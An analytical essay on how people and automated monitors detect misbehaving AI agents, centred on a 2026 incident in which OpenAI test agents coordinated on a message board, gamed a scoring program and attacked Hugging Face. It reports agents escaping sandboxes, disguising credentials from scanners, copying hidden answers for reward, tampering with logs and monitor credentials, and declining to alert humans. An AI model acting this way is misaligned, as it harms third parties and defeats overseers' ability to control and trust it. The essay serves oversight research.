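In practice, people read what an automated monitor flags. The monitor can be a simple program that reacts to unusual network traffic, or a second AI model that reads the agent's actions and reasoning. People can then warn only about what the monitor flags or what they happen to come across.

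### What people noticed before the attack

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could exploit software weaknesses. It had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main aim was to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that the agents could fool it.

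OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, shows that people or monitors had detected something wrong three times before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who or what noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents used a message board and reached the internet without permission | An internal team | Agents went on exchanging messages in June |
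| 27 June | Agents probed OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool, then on-call staff | Staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents crashed a shared internal service | A monitoring alert, then incident responders | OpenAI replaced the service, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face | OpenAI didn't know |
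| 19 July | Agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | A monitoring tool | OpenAI stopped the test and made the connection with Hugging Face on 20 July |

The on-call staff who investigated on 27 June traced the activity to ExploitGym agents and their message board. Yet OpenAI reports that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know that the message board existed or how much it mattered. The finding hadn't reached them after nine days, even though there was no vendor between them and the on-call staff.

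OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the test continue. One plausible reason is that behaviour that looked like hacking didn't seem alarming in a hacking test. OpenAI also says that misbehaviour by agents doesn't always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents, so it may have been unclear who should respond.

In early July OpenAI treated this as an ordinary security problem, closing the holes and reporting one to the software's maker. Those steps were necessary, but they didn't address the agents' tendency to look for holes. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents were back on the internet.

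### Who discovered the attack?

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face knew an autonomous AI agent was responsible but not whose it was. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

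Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its internal systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation of the same agents.

According to OpenAI, the activity that set off this alert played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of their role only when Hugging Face traced the attack to the company. Forlini (2026) concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate because it didn't alert the researchers running the test. OpenAI had monitors that could read agents' reasoning, but had mostly used them on its staff's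 coding work, not on research tests like this one.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* gives a slightly different version, in which OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI did learn of the attack from Hugging Face. But according to OpenAI's August report, its own alert prompted the investigation that connected its agents to the attack, and information from Hugging Face then supported the connection. OpenAI also knew by early July that agents had taken control of an internal service, which many people would already call a loss of control.

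The complaint makes much broader accusations. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources, that it broke its own policies, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give full details. These allegations are made "on information and belief" and are not a court's findings.

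OpenAI's August report, published before the lawsuit, contradicts some of this. In it, OpenAI attributes the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" and says the models lacked the safeguards on the versions its customers use. It also acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

The word "unexpected" is hard to accept entirely, since an OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet without permission more than six weeks before the attack. But the report doesn't show that anyone knew at the time that the agents were using other companies' services. The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as losing control. It would be more useful for judging whether people can warn in time if OpenAI disclosed how many of those incidents somebody noticed while they were happening.

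### The model that OpenAI paused

On 20 July, the day OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, it published an account of an earlier problem that it had handled better. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on one problem for very long periods. After several incidents, OpenAI paused employees' limited access to the model, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored access.

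In one incident, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, which OpenAI uses for internal messaging. It spent about an hour finding a way out of its closed environment and published the results on a public website, where other people used its idea. In another incident, it disguised a credential so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it.

OpenAI credits "limited, monitored" use for catching these problems, but doesn't say whether a person or a program noticed each one. A person could have noticed both without special tools, because the first left a public post and in the second the model told its user that it was getting round the scanner. Each session also had a user who presumably cared what the model was doing, whereas in the ExploitGym runs people were waiting only for each agent's score.

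The new monitor follows a whole session, because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something the user would never have approved. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour. It rated everything they missed as low severity, though another security team might well have given a higher rating to one of the misses, an unsuccessful attempt to get into other employees' computing environments without a good reason.

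### What disappears when AI does the rating

AI models are also taking over some of the labellers' work. A developer can replace the nurse and her nine colleagues by giving a model the two answers about painkillers, with written instructions, and asking which is better. The developer then trains the reward model on those choices, just as it would on human choices. For tasks such as programming, a program can check the result instead.

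Using AI raters instead of people can save a lot of money. If a human comparison costs $1 and an AI comparison costs one cent (both invented figures), a million comparisons cost $1 million with people and $10,000 with AI. AI raters can also read transcripts that no person has time for, as well as the violent and sexual material that harmed Mathenge, Okinyi and their colleagues in Nairobi.

There is less evidence on how well AI raters judge safety, and the studies described earlier gave mixed results. OpenAI tested its automatic reviewer, which customers can use to check an agent's risky actions, on some of the Hugging Face transcripts and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. That is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't report how many harmless actions the reviewer would have flagged in ordinary work, or how well people would have done on the same transcripts.

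Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data when making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. For example, one agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and given it an innocent description, but the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis suggested that the first had been too harsh, partly because other agents had approved the change.

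The investigators think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes, but they also say the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. Both claims are plausible, and together they support using AI to find passages that people should read, but not letting it decide what those passages mean.

Checking only the final result can hide even more. During training, OpenAI asked one agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where OpenAI kept the original, copied it and received a reward for a correct answer. Later reviews found that this kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the main model in the attack. A program that checks only the answer would record the copied software as a success. A labeller who read how the agent got it would have had a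 good chance of noticing the break-in, particularly because these models often wrote openly about cheating in their reasoning.

Developers could ask an AI rater to look for such things and write comments, as the nurse did about the liver, but it would look for what the developer had thought to ask about. The Nairobi worker who realised that people didn't know their glasses were filming noticed something outside the task. People can also take a warning elsewhere if the company ignores it. If xAI had used AI raters, they could have labelled the "undress" images as instructed, and Business Insider would have had far fewer people to interview.

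Wijk and colleagues found no agent in the Hugging Face attack that tried to alert a human, although many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, because it considered this social engineering. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human. One of these wrote that reporting wasn't its task, and others saw no way to report. Labellers have given similar reasons. The investigators used AI to search for agents that tried or considered reporting, so they may have missed a few.

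If 1,200 people had been on that message board, each with an independent 1% chance of telling someone in charge, the chance of at least one report would have been

$$1 - 0.99^{1200} > 0.9999$$

But the agents weren't independent. About 95% of those involved in the attack were copies of the same model, and they influenced one another through the message board. A developer that replaces a varied group of workers with copies of one model may get many more observers but hardly any more chances of a warning.

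### Who checks the alerts?

OpenAI has since put monitors that read agents' reasoning on far more of its training and testing. It says these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be true, although it is easier to catch an attack after studying it. An earlier alert wouldn't have been enough, because people received the 27 June alert in time and let the test continue.

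OpenAI's new rule for responding to alerts may therefore matter more than the monitors. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying, and the most serious alerts page them at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This would make pausing the default, whereas in June the staff apparently needed a reason to stop the test.

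Under the rule, false alarms take up a lot of staff time. Suppose a monitor watches 50,000 agent runs a day, of which five are dangerous. It catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. Staff get about 250 false alarms and four or five real ones each day. If each takes half an hour to check, that is 127 hours of work, a full day for about 16 people. Suppose OpenAI makes the monitor less sensitive, so that it catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.05%. Two people can then handle the alerts, but the monitor misses two dangerous runs a day instead of one every other day.

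Researchers whose experiments keep stopping will probably ask for the less sensitive setting. OpenAI has said that it made the first version of its safeguards for the paused model deliberately conservative and has been tuning them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The tuning is reasonable, but the person who reviews alerts can't tell from the alerts alone whether it has gone too far, because she never sees the runs that the safeguards miss.

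She could find out by reading some runs that the monitor did not flag. If OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents (an assumed figure, since it hasn't published the real one), the 1,200 on the message board would have been 4% of them. A random sample of 50 would have included at least one with a probability of

$$1 - 0.96^{50} \approx 0.87$$

A person could read only about 1% of a 2-million-token transcript in an hour, so she would still need AI to suggest where to look. Choosing the transcripts at random would at least keep the monitor from controlling which runs she sees, but it wouldn't reliably catch a danger that appears in one run out of 10,000.

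Agents can also cause the monitors watching them to fail. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 19 July, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained false output that agents had inserted as a test. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The investigators' examples of tampering were small and obvious, but they point out that better tampering would be harder to find. Somebody therefore needs to compare the transcripts with records that the agents can't reach.

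### Is human warning becoming marginal?

Developers should rely mostly on software to detect a known kind of misbehaviour in thousands of runs. People can't read that many, and agents act too quickly for a weekly meeting about test results to help. The agents had been on their main message board for less than three days when the attack began. People had seen warning signs in May, June and early July without stopping what followed, whereas the new monitors might have led OpenAI to pause the test.

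That case holds only if monitors can recognise the next danger. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. The agents in this attack mostly described in their reasoning what they were doing. If newer models sometimes hide their reasoning, as reported, a monitor that reads it may miss a similar attack.

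AI agents can sometimes question a goal, so the claim that only people can question the goals, the schedule and the monitors is too strong if taken literally. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some agents worked out that their tasks were impossible. But they kept looking for ways to get a passing score, and 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board were among those 198. A person who suspected that about a fifth of the test was impossible could have proposed removing those tasks, or giving agents credit for reporting that a task couldn't be solved. The test's creators had already suggested that some tasks might be impossible.

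People also questioned the evidence after the attack. Wijk and colleagues first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that this selection left gaps, and OpenAI gave them a much more complete set of 1,196. Their analysis agents could search the transcripts provided, but the investigators had to notice the problem with the selection and persuade OpenAI to widen it. They couldn't question OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the incident, which were outside the agreed scope.

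The most relevant human warning reportedly came months before the attack, when two OpenAI employees told executives that monitoring during tests was poor. A monitor that is switched off can't send an alert about it, so a person has to notice. If the letter from members of Congress is accurate, the employees had identified the problem but had no power to change the monitoring or the release schedule, which executives put first.

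In its new plan, which covers employee reports as well as automated alerts, OpenAI promises to make clear who can pause or end a run. The plan should also let an employee ask for a pause because a monitor is missing, without waiting for an agent to trigger an alert.
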